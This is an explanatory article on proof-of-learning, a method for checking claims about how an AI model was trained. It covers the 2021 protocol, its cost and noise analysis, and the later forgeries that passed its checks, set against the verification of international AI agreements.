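# Broken proof-of-learning schemes and the verification of AI training claims

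## Claims about AI training and the records that could support them

Proof-of-learning is a method for checking how a developer trained an AI model. The developer keeps a record during training, then gives it to a checker, who repeats parts of the training and compares the results with the record. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, March 2021) proposed the first such scheme. Within months, other researchers had forged records that passed its checks.

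Jia and colleagues had fairly ordinary disputes in mind, such as who owns a stolen model or whether a rented computer really did the work. The idea has since spread to arms control. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an international agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training. The draft relies heavily on verification because the parties would not trust each other. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), written by Chinese, American and other researchers, examines how the two countries could turn goals for AI governance into claims that someone can check, many of which would concern training.

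### How training works

A neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI models, uses a long list of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Open-1B, a small language model from the company Gensyn, has 1.61 billion weights (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026, *OPEN-1B*). Training is the search for weights that produce good outputs.

The search usually begins with random weights. The developer then repeats one step a great many times. The computer draws a small batch of examples from the training data, runs the model on them, and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. Next it computes the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each weight moved a little. Finally it nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, step $i$ is

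$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta \, \nabla \hat{L}_{i-1}$$

where $W$ stands for all the weights together, $\nabla \hat{L}$ is the gradient of the average loss over the batch, and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the nudge. This procedure is stochastic gradient descent ("stochastic" because chance decides which examples land in which batch). Developers use many refinements of it, but the skeleton stays the same.

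Open-1B trained on 400 billion tokens, or word fragments, at about 4.7 million per step for most of the run. That makes roughly 85,000 steps, each starting from the weights the previous step produced.

During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at one moment. Gensyn published one for every 100 steps. Checkpoints let a developer resume after a crash and let an outsider test one stretch of the run without repeating everything before it. The outsider loads a checkpoint, feeds in the same batches, and sees whether training arrives at the next checkpoint.

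### Why an honest run does not repeat exactly

That test is not simple, because training usually doesn't give the same result twice. Two developers who follow the same recipe in good faith end up with different weights, partly because they start from different random weights and shuffle the data differently. They can remove much of that difference by sharing a seed, the number from which a computer generates its "random" choices. However, Donaghy and colleagues point out that an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA chip and an Apple chip produce three different random sequences from one seed, and that common data-loading software changes the order of the batches when the number of machines changes.

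The arithmetic is harder to reproduce exactly. Computers store numbers to a limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of a sum can affect the result. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding a second 4 leaves it at 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the last few. An AI chip splits a long sum across thousands of parallel lanes and combines the pieces in a pattern that depends on the hardware. *Verde* (2025), a paper on checking outsourced machine learning, explains that results can differ even between chips from one manufacturer that follow the same arithmetic standard.

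Differences this small can grow during training. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reports that changing one weight by a single bit, the smallest possible amount, was enough to make the final models vary about as much as other sources of randomness did. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, likewise found that disturbing a single weight early in training reliably makes two otherwise identical runs diverge, though this sensitivity fades quickly as training goes on.

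The drift can affect a model's behaviour as well as its weights. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on arithmetic puzzles, keeping the seed and data order fixed and varying only how the software divided each batch for processing. Across six such settings, the model solved between 33% and 46% of the puzzles and admitted between 19% and 85% of its failures. When they repeated one setting exactly, all five runs matched bit for bit, so the differences between settings came from the arithmetic.

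Engineers can remove this noise, but Donaghy and colleagues put the cost at about five times that of well-optimised ordinary training. Gensyn rewrote the basic operations so that every supported chip performs them in the same fixed order, and anyone can now replay any step of Open-1B's training and get identical bits. Without such measures, an exact comparison is useless as a test of honesty. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) says that a mismatch between digital fingerprints "proves nothing", because an honest repeat would not match either.

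### What an agreement might need checked

An agreement on AI could contain many rules about training, but a developer or state would have to support only a few kinds of claims.

- The computing power used. A developer might claim that a run stayed below $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.
- The data used or left out. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, gives the example of whether a language model's training text contained code for exploiting security flaws.
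- The method. A rule might cap the share of training steps that use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. The verification developer Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, suggests a broader claim, that training is following agreed code and data.
- That no other run took place. A state might declare three large training runs and claim that there was no fourth.

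Rules can combine these. Shavit imagines one that would bar developers from training a model past a certain score on agreed tests if the model has had more than a certain amount of reinforcement learning on writing code.

Computing power gets the most attention. In *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), scientific advisers to the UN named it as one of the most promising things to verify, because frontier models require it. But when Ansari (2026) compared rules in the EU, the United States and Britain in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, he found that all three relied on figures reported by developers, with no independent technical way to confirm them.

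Evidence about one training run, however good, cannot show that no other run took place, because another run could have used different machines. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates checking that declared uses of AI chips match the owner's description from checking that there are no undeclared uses. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, lists the "asymmetric burden of proof" for negative claims among the main difficulties. No single inspection can establish such a claim, because one hidden data centre elsewhere would refute it.

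### What finished weights leave open

An inspector checking a claim about AI training might start by examining the model's weights, since training produces them. The developer could show them to the inspector under suitable secrecy.

A trained model's weights reveal little about the computing power used to produce them. Open-1B and OLMo 2 1B, a model from another open project, are in the same size class, yet OLMo's developers trained on about ten times as many tokens. Counting the weights would not show that difference. Testing the models might, since more training generally gives better results. But better data and methods do too, and an inspector who sees only the finished model cannot easily separate these causes.

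The obstacle to verifying claims about training data is partly one of principle. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that two datasets with no example in common can lead to the same weights, because different batches can produce practically the same update. The paper compares a model to a Lego castle built with bricks borrowed from friends. If two friends own identical bricks, nobody can tell from the finished castle whose brick was used. The paper is about requests to delete personal data, but the same problem applies to a treaty that bans some kind of training data, because a developer cannot prove from the weights alone that it left that data out.

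Statistical tests detect weak traces of training data. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 methods for telling whether a given text was in a language model's training data, using models whose training data is public. Each method's score is the chance that it ranks a text from the training data above a comparable text from outside it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. The best methods averaged 0.68, which is far too low to justify accusing a government of breaking a treaty. These tests use a model's outputs, such as the probability it gives to each word, and someone with access to the weights might do better.

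And for the claim that no other run took place, the weights of one model are beside the point.

### Records and how to check them

The remaining option is evidence about the training process. The literature generally uses "prover" for the party that trained a model and makes a claim about the training, and "verifier" for the party that checks the claim. The prover gives the verifier a training transcript containing the checkpoints, the data used between them in order, and the training settings, including the random seed.

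A signed statement would take far fewer resources to produce than a transcript. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a scheme in which developers sign claims about their data, code, settings and chips, and tie each claim to one exact model file. The signature shows who made the claim and which file it concerns, but a developer can sign a false claim. To check whether the claim is true, the verifier needs something to test, such as a transcript.

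The test is re-execution: repeating a stretch of training from one checkpoint to see whether it leads to the next. Suppose the transcript contains the checkpoint $W_t$ and, $k$ steps later, the checkpoint $W_{t+k}$. The verifier starts from $W_t$, runs the $k$ steps with the recorded data, and gets weights $W'_{t+k}$. Because of the hardware noise, these will rarely equal $W_{t+k}$ exactly, so the verifier accepts the stretch if

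$$\lVert W_{t+k} - W'_{t+k} \rVert < \delta$$

where the left side is the distance between the two sets of weights and $\delta$ is the tolerance, the difference that the verifier will put down to noise. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, describe how the verifier is supposed to choose it. The tolerance must exceed the gaps that honest re-execution produces, and it must lie far below the distance between two complete runs of the same recipe with different random choices. If it is too tight, the verifier rejects honest provers. If it is too loose, a dishonest one has room to hide. Fang and colleagues add that nobody has a precise enough model of the noise to find the best setting.

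A forged transcript is one that passes verification although the training it describes did not take place as stated. Ideally, verification would be sound, meaning that the verifier would accept a false claim only with a small, known probability. Shavit's version for treaties also considers computing time, counting a scheme as hard to forge if no method that uses less than a given amount can pass with more than a set probability. The scheme must also accept nearly all honest transcripts, because otherwise a scheme that rejected everything would count as a success.

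A commitment limits when the prover can fabricate records. It is a short cryptographic fingerprint, published early, that fixes data or weights without revealing them. Any later change to the data changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second dataset with the same fingerprint. In *OVIG* (2026), a design for outsourced training, the prover trains the model and publishes commitments to the course of the training and to the final weights. After that, a random draw picks stretches of the training for a committee to re-execute, and the prover is paid only if every one of them falls within the tolerance.

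Thudi and colleagues concluded that even a genuine transcript of the whole training run cannot formally prove that certain data was not used. A developer can at most show that it followed a procedure open to outside scrutiny.

### Three grounds for trusting a record

Why should a verifier believe a transcript that passes? The answers in the literature rest on quite different foundations.

One ground for trusting a training record is that no known forgery has succeeded. Researchers propose a check, try to fool it, fail, and argue that others would fail too. The 2021 scheme relied on this argument. Fang and colleagues recount that its designers gave up the strict guarantees of cryptography so that the scheme could handle large neural networks, and supported it with experiments in which forging a record took at least as much work as honest training. The strength of such an argument depends on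 who has tried to break the scheme, how hard, and for how long. A single forgery that takes little work is enough to defeat it, however many earlier attempts failed.

A claim about training can also rest on mathematical proof. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that a computation was done correctly, without revealing anything else about it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes designs in which the prover first commits to a dataset and a set of weights, then proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. These proofs also depend on assumptions, such as that nobody can find two inputs with the same fingerprint, but cryptographers state those assumptions precisely and have tried for decades to break many of them. The survey describes proofs of training as still at the stage of early formal definitions and prototypes.

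The last basis for supporting a claim is physical control of the hardware. If inspectors can examine the chips, or the chips keep logs that their owner cannot alter unnoticed, the verifier has evidence that does not come from the prover's own files. Shavit warns that an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its security features, but expects most such attacks to leave damage that an inspector would find. Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now, but judges that security hardware fit for a treaty and proofs of training both still need research. Baker and colleagues likewise expect that states could evade the methods based on chips and sensors until that research makes substantial progress.

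A real agreement would probably mix these grounds, which makes it harder to say what the failure of one scheme means for the rest. A treaty sceptic, someone who doubts that an international agreement limiting AI could be verified or enforced, can correctly point out that experts published a way to check training and that other experts soon fooled it. But that scheme's security rested on nobody having forged it yet. This leaves open what a sceptic should conclude about AI treaties when schemes of that sort fail.

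## The 2021 proof-of-learning protocol and its case for security

Jia and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, designed proof-of-learning for two situations. The first is an ownership dispute, in which someone copies a model's weights, perhaps with an insider's help, and claims to have trained the model. A court or other arbitrator then has to decide who is right. The second is outsourced training, in which a model's owner spreads the work over other people's machines. A worker that breaks down or cheats can return false updates and spoil the run, so the owner wants evidence that each worker did its share. The paper does not discuss arms control.

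*Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning*, a 2021 blog post about the scheme by Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, compares owning a model to owning a car. You own a car because you paid for it, and on this view a developer owns a model because it did the computation to train it. To prove ownership, the developer therefore has to prove that it did the computation. A thief may have the final weights, but only the developer has the long series of intermediate weights from training.

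Proof-of-learning descends from proof-of-work, which Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed in 1992 as a defence against junk mail. Proof-of-work requires a computer to solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computation to solve and very little to check. Bitcoin uses such puzzles, and their solutions have no other use, whereas a developer would train the model anyway. Jia and colleagues therefore leave training unchanged and ask only for better record-keeping, which they consider perhaps the scheme's greatest advantage. Watermarking, an older way of marking ownership, trains secret responses into the model and can make it less accurate.

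The scheme has to satisfy two requirements on cost, counting both computation and storage. Let $C_T$ be the cost of honest training, $C_V$ the verifier's cost and $C_A$ the forger's cost. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[C_V] \le \mathbb{E}[C_T] \le \mathbb{E}[C_A]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the chance events in training. Checking should cost no more than training, and forging should cost no less. The right-hand inequality must hold for every strategy a forger might use, apart from simply training the model. Someone who repeats the whole training run to get a transcript has saved nothing, so the authors do not count that as breaking the scheme.

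"Proof-of-Learning: Definitions and Practice" assumes a forger who knows the final weights, the model's architecture and the training settings, and who can read and alter the training data. The forger does not know the owner's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the batches.

### What the prover records

The formal definition of a proof is a bundle of four items:

$$\mathcal{P} = (\mathbb{W}, \mathbb{I}, \mathbb{H}, \mathbb{A})$$

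- $\mathbb{W}$ contains the checkpoints.
- $\mathbb{I}$ lists the data points that went into each step, in order.
- $\mathbb{H}$ contains cryptographic fingerprints of those data points, which the paper calls signatures.
- $\mathbb{A}$ is auxiliary information, such as the architecture, the loss function, the variant of gradient descent and the learning rate.

To create the proof, the prover draws the starting weights from a standard random distribution and records which distribution it used. It then trains for $E$ epochs, or passes through the data. In each epoch, the prover shuffles the data into $S$ batches and takes one training step per batch, recording the batch's data points, their fingerprints and the settings. It also saves the weights every $k$ steps. A run has $E \cdot S$ steps, so the transcript contains about $ES/k$ checkpoints.

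The prover encrypts the transcript so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and publishes it with a timestamp. These precautions prevent a thief from simply copying the transcript along with the model or claiming to have published it first.

An owner with private data can publish only the fingerprints and hand over the data points later, if a dispute arises and the verifier asks for them. Without the fingerprints, a dishonest prover could publish a plausible series of checkpoints and then look for data that would fit.

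### How the verifier checks it

The verifier first checks the starting weights. Developers usually draw these from one of a few well-known distributions, so the verifier can apply a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which assesses whether a set of numbers plausibly came from a given distribution. The verifier tests each layer of the network separately and rejects the transcript if any layer fails.

Jia and colleagues found the test very sensitive when they tried it on two image-recognition networks, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50. On average, ResNet-20 failed after seven training steps and ResNet-50 after one, when both still classified images barely better than chance. A thief would therefore have trouble passing off trained weights as untrained ones.

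The verifier then measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints and picks the $Q$ largest movements in each epoch. For each of these, it checks the data against the fingerprints and re-executes the $k$ steps. If any re-execution falls outside the tolerance $\delta$, the verifier rejects the whole transcript.

Why check the largest movements? Genuine training tends to move in small steps, because large ones overshoot. A thief who wants to connect a cheap, half-trained model to a stolen one has to get across the distance between them somewhere. The authors tested this by joining two genuine but unrelated stretches of training. The gap at the join was about as large as the distance between two independently trained models, and far larger than any genuine update, so checking the single largest movement in each epoch was enough to find it. A verifier who instead picked the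 same number of steps at random, 200 in all, would have had only a 1-in-390 chance of hitting the gap. (Later designs do select stretches at random, with other safeguards.)

"Proof-of-Learning: Definitions and Practice" acknowledges a weakness in this rule. A forger who knows $Q$, or who faces a small $Q$, can steer the verifier towards stretches of training that would pass the check. The paper suggests using a large $Q$, adding some random checks or testing the model's performance from time to time, but reports no experiments on these remedies.

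In symbols, the two limits on the tolerance are

$$\max_t \varepsilon(t) < \delta < d_{\text{ref}}$$

where $\varepsilon(t)$ is the reproduction error, the gap between recorded and recomputed weights for the stretch that begins at step $t$, and $d_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference distance between two independently trained models. That leaves a wide range. In the blog post, Jia and colleagues put $\delta$ at about a hundredth of the reference distance. In the paper they suggest using the average size of a few training updates, or letting the law fix acceptable values.

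Another difficulty is that the protocol cannot check whether the training settings the prover supplies are correct. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) acknowledged this in *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?*, a note by some of the scheme's designers. They also clarified that the verifier should choose $k$. The original paper had said only that the choice makes no difference to an honest prover.

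### Models that start from other models

Many developers start with a model that already works instead of random weights, and train it further on new data. This takes less compute and often gives better results. An honest developer who did this would fail the test on the starting weights.

The verifier cannot skip the test in such cases, because a thief could then train a stolen model for a few more steps, keep a genuine transcript of those steps, and claim that the stolen weights were a lucky random initialization.

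Jia and colleagues propose a chain of trust for training that begins from an existing model. The transcript must come with an earlier, published proof for that model. That proof may depend on another, and so on back to a random start. The verifier keeps a list of proofs it has already accepted, so it can check most links with only a lookup.

The longer the chain, the more likely an honest prover is to fail verification, because the chance that the whole chain passes is the product of the chances for its links. If ten proofs each pass with probability 0.99, all ten pass with probability about 0.90. "Proof-of-Learning: Definitions and Practice" acknowledges that this limits the scheme for very long chains, and says that nobody yet had the practical experience to judge how serious the limit would be.

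### What verification costs

The verifier re-executes $Q$ stretches of $k$ steps in each of $E$ epochs, or $E \cdot Q \cdot k$ steps altogether. As a share of the whole run, this is

$$\frac{E \cdot Q \cdot k}{E \cdot S} = \frac{Qk}{S}$$

In the main experiments, training took 200 epochs of 390 steps, or 78,000 steps in total. With $k = 100$ and $Q = 1$, the verifier recomputes 20,000 of them, about 26%. Each epoch contains only three full stretches of 100 steps, so $Q$ can be at most 3, and the verifier then recomputes 77% of the training.

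A smaller $k$ makes checking cheaper, but the prover has to store more. ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, which take up roughly 1.1 megabytes at four bytes each. That gives the following costs for $Q = 1$:

| Steps between checkpoints ($k$) | Checkpoints | Steps recomputed | Share of training | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78,000 | 200 | 0.26% | 84 GB |
| 10 | 7,800 | 2,000 | 2.6% | 8.4 GB |
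| 100 | 780 | 20,000 | 26% | 0.84 GB |
| 390 (one epoch) | 200 | 78,000 | 100% | 0.22 GB |

The last row matters because "Proof-of-Learning: Definitions and Practice" notes that developers commonly save a checkpoint every epoch anyway, so a prover could create a proof with no extra storage. But the verifier would then have to repeat the entire run. Saving checkpoints more often reduces the verifier's computation but takes more storage, so a user has to choose how to balance the two.

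Storing weights at half the usual precision halves the figures in the last column and adds little error. Replacing most of the weights with fingerprints would save far more storage, but even an honest repeat of the training would not match them because of hardware noise. The paper leaves the design of a noise-tolerant fingerprint to future work.

Verification also exposes the training data. The authors give a formula for the expected share of the dataset that the verifier sees:

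$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{Qk}{S}\right)^E$$

With $k = 1$ and $Q = 1$, this is about 40%. With $k = 100$, it is nearly 100%, because the verifier looks at a quarter of the data in each of 200 epochs. Holding back private data until a dispute arises therefore delays disclosure without reducing it much. The paper mentions cryptographic methods that could let the two parties compute on the data without revealing it, with additional overhead.

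### How closely training repeats

The scheme depends on honest training being repeatable over short stretches. Jia and colleagues tested this with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. Each dataset has 50,000 small training images, in 10 categories for CIFAR-10 and 100 for CIFAR-100.

They trained each network, then retrained it from the same starting weights with the same batches and settings. They divided the largest reproduction error by the reference distance, so an error of 0 means a perfect repeat and an error of 1 means that the repeat is as far from the original as an independently trained model would be. Jia and colleagues report these results, using ordinary straight-line distance between the sets of weights:

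| What the verifier repeats | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| The whole run | 0.955 | 0.815 |
| The whole run, with deterministic operations | 0.569 | 0.816 |

Repeating a single training step gives almost the same weights, but repeating the whole CIFAR-10 run gives a model nearly as far from the original as an unrelated model would be, even with everything the experimenters could control held fixed. The verifier therefore has to restart from the prover's own checkpoint at the beginning of each stretch of training. If it continued from its own recomputed weights, it would soon reject honest provers.

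Deterministic operations remove some of the randomness from the basic calculations but run more slowly. They cut the whole-run error for ResNet-20 by about 40%, but also lowered the model's accuracy by more than one percentage point. They made no difference for ResNet-50, probably because most of its noise came from a source that the software did not control. On CIFAR-10, saving a checkpoint every epoch reduced the error more than deterministic operations did, with no loss of speed or accuracy.

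According to Fang and colleagues, the original experiments created and checked proofs on two different machines. That makes the results more useful, since a court would not normally have the owner's computer.

The tolerance is also loose compared with these errors. A $\delta$ of one hundredth of the reference distance is about ten times the largest single-step error on CIFAR-10, and any error within $\delta$ passes, whatever its cause.

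The evidence is good, but it covers only two small image classifiers. Even Open-1B has about 6,000 times as many weights as ResNet-20. The noise is also more avoidable than it seemed in 2021. *Optimistic verifiable training by controlling hardware nondeterminism*, from 2024, reports exact repeats of entire training runs across three types of NVIDIA chip, for ResNet-50 and GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights.

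### Why forging was supposed to be expensive

Repeatability helps an honest prover. To show that the scheme also stops a dishonest one, Jia and colleagues began with entropy, which measures how much information it takes to single out one outcome from all the possible ones. They add a noise term to the usual training step:

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta \nabla \hat{L}_t + z_t$$

where $z_t$ is the noise from the hardware and software. The next weights depend on the current weights, the batch and the settings, but not on anything earlier. With the batch order and settings fixed, the only uncertain part of each step is the noise. The authors assume that this noise is independent from step to step and always follows the same distribution, so each step adds the same amount of entropy, $H(z)$. After $T$ steps the total is $T \cdot H(z)$.

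Entropy is logarithmic, so when it grows at a steady rate, the number of possible paths grows exponentially. If the noise added just one bit per step, a run of 78,000 steps could follow about $2^{78{,}000}$ paths. A thief would have essentially no chance of recreating the owner's exact transcript by retraining.

However, a thief can use any transcript that passes verification and ends at the stolen weights or at a model that works about as well, not just the owner's exact transcript. The growth of entropy does not show that such a transcript is hard to find and, if anything, more possible paths mean more candidates.

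The noise makes the owner's path impossible to guess, but it is also why the verifier needs a tolerance. "Proof-of-Learning: Definitions and Practice" notes that better random-number generators might remove most of the noise, and describes this as desirable because training would be easier to check. But with no noise, $H(z)$ is zero and the theorem offers no protection. The owner's secret would then be only its random choices, such as the seed and the batch order.

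To deal with thieves who would accept any passing transcript, the authors considered running training backwards. The thief knows the final weights $W_T$ and looks for weights $W_{T-1}$ from which one training step leads to them, then repeats the process until it reaches something that looks like a random start. Each backward step means solving

$$W_{t-1} - W_t - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}(W_{t-1}) = 0$$

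for $W_{t-1}$. The unknown weights appear twice, once on their own and once inside the gradient, and for a deep network nobody knows a formula that isolates them. A computer has to guess, see how far off the guess is, and improve it. Even checking one guess means computing a gradient, which is the main expense of a normal training step. A backward step therefore costs at least as much as a forward one. In tests on LeNet-5, a small network for reading handwritten digits, it cost roughly ten times as much or more.

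The thief might try to save work by taking fewer, larger steps backwards. In a further test on LeNet-5, which undid 50 steps at various learning rates, errors grew quickly after a few steps when the rate was above 0.0001. On the larger networks, transcripts made by running 50 steps backwards had errors of 0.048 for CIFAR-10 and 0.016 for CIFAR-100. Both exceed a tolerance of 0.01 and are well above the errors of honest single steps. The backward runs also failed to reach believable starting weights. For CIFAR-10, the lowest p-value in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was around $10^{-28}$, below the threshold of 0.01.

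The paper also covers thieves who work forwards. A thief who joins unrelated stretches of training leaves a large gap, which the check on the biggest movements is meant to find. The thief could instead add a term to the loss function that pulls the weights towards the stolen ones, but the verifier would see that term in the transcript, and computing it requires the final weights, which an honest developer would not yet have. Hiding the same pull in the training data seemed impractical, because in the paper's experiments it took far more computation than training did.

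### Where the argument stops

The requirement on the resources needed to forge a proof covers every possible strategy. Jia and colleagues offer a theorem about recreating the owner's exact training path, an argument about running training backwards, and experiments on several forward strategies. None of this gives a lower bound on the resources needed for forging in general.

Even the argument about backward training is incomplete. *Proof-of-Learning: Definitions and Practice* only conjectures that undoing a training run with numerical equation-solvers always takes at least as much computation as training. Its authors were "not aware of a mechanism to prove this formally". A proof would cover only forgers who use such solvers.

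"Proof-of-Learning: Definitions and Practice" extends its argument from these cases to all forgers by claiming that anyone producing an ordered series of weights could realistically do so only forwards or backwards. This claim is the weakest part of the argument. The verifier applies a fixed set of tests to a finished transcript, and none of them requires the forger to have produced the weights in either direction. The transcript only has to look right, to within the tolerance, in the places the verifier checks.

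In their abstract, Jia and colleagues nonetheless state that a forger must do at least as much work as gradient descent itself. They were more careful in their blog post, and described the evidence fairly, when they wrote that checking the top one or two steps per epoch is enough "against the several spoofing procedures we considered".

Cryptographers usually deal with unknown attacks through a reduction. They show that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve some other problem that has long defeated experts. The designers of proof-of-learning hoped that gradient descent would be similarly hard to reverse, but had no reduction to support this. Fang and colleagues, a team that includes those designers, later wrote out the assumption that the scheme needs. For any algorithm $F$ that takes the dataset $D$ and the final weights $W_T$ and produces a transcript of valid steps,

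$$\mathbb{E}[C(F(D, W_T))] \ge \mathbb{E}[C(\mathcal{P})]$$

where $C$ is the cost and $\mathcal{P}$ is a transcript from honest training that ends at the same weights. Whether this is true depends on an open question in learning theory: does knowing where a training run ended make it cheaper to find a valid path there? Even a favourable answer would leave transcripts with invalid steps, which might slip under the tolerance or escape the check on the largest movements.

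A stronger guarantee is possible in principle. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) prove a limit on the probability that a transcript with a given number of invalid steps will pass, under stated assumptions about what the trainer can do. The 2021 scheme had no such proven limit. In August 2021, Zhang, Liu and colleagues wrote in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* that its designers "did not provide a proof to back their claim" and reported forging transcripts with less work than training takes. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a survey of the field, still listed making proof-of-learning robust to forgers as an open problem.

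## The assumptions that forged training records exposed

In August 2021, five months after Jia and colleagues published proof-of-learning, Zhang and colleagues at Zhejiang University forged transcripts that stayed within the verifier's tolerance and took less time to make than honest training.

*On the Fundamental Limits of Formally (Dis)Proving Robustness in Proof-of-Learning* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) reported a broader break, with two more forgeries. Its eight authors included all seven designers of the 2021 scheme. They revised the paper in 2023 and retitled it *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*.

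One of their forgeries stayed within the verifier's tolerance even when the verifier re-executed every stretch of training. They calculate that forging a stretch takes at most the computation of one forward pass (running the model once without computing a gradient), while one honest training step takes about three times that. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, the forger therefore does at most about 1/300 of the honest computation.

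The other forgery defeated the rule for choosing which stretches of training to check. The forger had to do real training only for the stretches that the verifier would pick. If the verifier checked five ten-step stretches in each 390-step epoch, the forger would have to train for only 50 steps per epoch, about 13% of the steps that honest training would take.

Fang and colleagues also asked what would have to be true for a scheme of this kind to be secure. They isolated three assumptions:

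- Reproducibility: honest noise fits under a known tolerance.
- Representativeness: the part of the transcript that the verifier checks vouches for the rest.
- Cheapness: knowing a model's final weights does not make a valid transcript cheaper to produce.

The forgeries broke the reproducibility and representativeness assumptions as the 2021 scheme had implemented them. Attempts to break the cheapness assumption failed, as did attempts to prove it.

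### How far the first forgery reached

Zhang and colleagues counted a forgery as successful if it had smaller reproduction errors than an honest transcript and took less time and storage to produce. They tested the two networks from the original experiments and a third, ResNet-18, on ten categories of larger photographs.

The forgery method worked only for transcripts of certain lengths. On CIFAR-10, the faster version succeeded with between 1,000 and 6,000 steps, compared with 78,000 in the honest run. The errors in shorter transcripts were too large, and longer transcripts took more time to forge than honest training took. On CIFAR-100, the range was narrower, from 1,500 to 4,000 steps. The forger could use the weakest of four chips and still finish before an honest prover using the strongest. A simpler version of the attack failed. On CIFAR-10, it took about as long as honest training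 and left errors about eight times as large.

In their note of May 2022, Fang and colleagues disputed parts of this. Even the honest transcripts in the forgery paper had errors about ten times smaller than those in the original experiments. The designers had seen such small errors only when they created and checked a transcript on the same machine, so they suspected that Zhang and colleagues had done the same. That setup would assume that the forger could use the verifier's own computer. They could not confirm their suspicion because they did not yet have the code.

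They also objected that the forger, rather than the verifier, had chosen the checkpoint interval. When they saved a checkpoint every 10 steps instead of every 100, the forgery failed on CIFAR-100.

Once the code was available, Fang and colleagues tried the forgery again. It passed at the settings Zhang and colleagues had chosen, so the attack did work. It still failed on CIFAR-100 with a checkpoint every 10 steps, and it did much worse on that dataset than on CIFAR-10 despite extensive tuning. Zhang and colleagues had also estimated that each round of their search took as much work as three gradient computations, but timings of their code suggest about 14. Their measured running times were still shorter than honest training within the ranges above, so the result holds, but more narrowly than their abstract implies. There they claim a valid proof at "significantly less cost" without mentioning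 these limits.

The designers criticised Zhang and colleagues for assuming that the forger knows the tolerance, but they made the same assumption in the 2022 version of their own paper. The assumption is reasonable, since cryptographers generally assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except its secret keys. The designers also wrote in the May 2022 note that the scheme's problems were "easily addressed" once the forger had no direct access to the training data. Later that year, the same group published a forgery that did not need the training data.

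### Whether honest noise fits under a known tolerance

The reproducibility assumption is that some tolerance $\delta$ covers the noise at every step of honest training. A large enough $\delta$ always does, but the verifier has to know a value that also excludes false steps.

The 2021 scheme used one tolerance for the whole run, on the assumption that the noise follows the same distribution at every step. But Zhang and colleagues observed that honest errors are usually larger early in training than later, when the model has settled. A tolerance wide enough for the early steps is therefore wider than necessary for the later ones. They suggested tightening the tolerance as training proceeds, but added that a forger could adapt to this.

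An invented example shows why the verifier can't just choose a stricter value. Suppose an honest repeat of a stretch lands within 4 units of the recorded weights in 99% of cases, within 6 in 99.9%, and within 9 in 99.99%. A forger can, with little computation, make false stretches that all miss by 5 units. The verifier checks 200 stretches and rejects the transcript if any one fails.

| Tolerance | Chance that an honest transcript passes | Forged transcript |
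|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13% | Fails |
| 6 | 82% | Passes |
| 9 | 98% | Passes |

The first figure is $0.99^{200}$, assuming that the stretches are independent. Even a 1% error rate per stretch means that most honest provers fail at least one of 200 checks and are rejected. The verifier therefore has reason to loosen the tolerance, but here any setting that accepts honest provers at a reasonable rate also accepts the forger.

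Fang and colleagues proved two lemmas about this trade-off. Let $g$ be the change in the weights over one honest step, which varies a little with the noise, and let $\bar{g}$ be its average. Suppose that the verifier wants to accept a share $\tau$ of honest steps. The first lemma says that there is a smallest tolerance that does so:

$$\delta_{\min}(\tau) = \min \{\delta : \Pr[\lVert g - \bar{g} \rVert \le \delta] = \tau\}$$

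This is because, as a ball around $\bar{g}$ grows from radius zero, the chance that an honest update falls inside it rises from 0 to 1 without jumps, provided no single noise value has positive probability. At some radius, that chance must equal $\tau$. The argument works for all the usual distance measures between sets of weights.

The companion lemma concerns false steps. If the verifier will accept at most a share $\lambda$ of them, the tolerance can be no larger than $\delta_{\max}(\lambda)$. When $\delta_{\min}(\tau)$ is greater than $\delta_{\max}(\lambda)$, no tolerance can meet both requirements. In the example, accepting 99.9% of honest stretches requires a tolerance of at least 6, while rejecting the forger requires a tolerance of at most 5.

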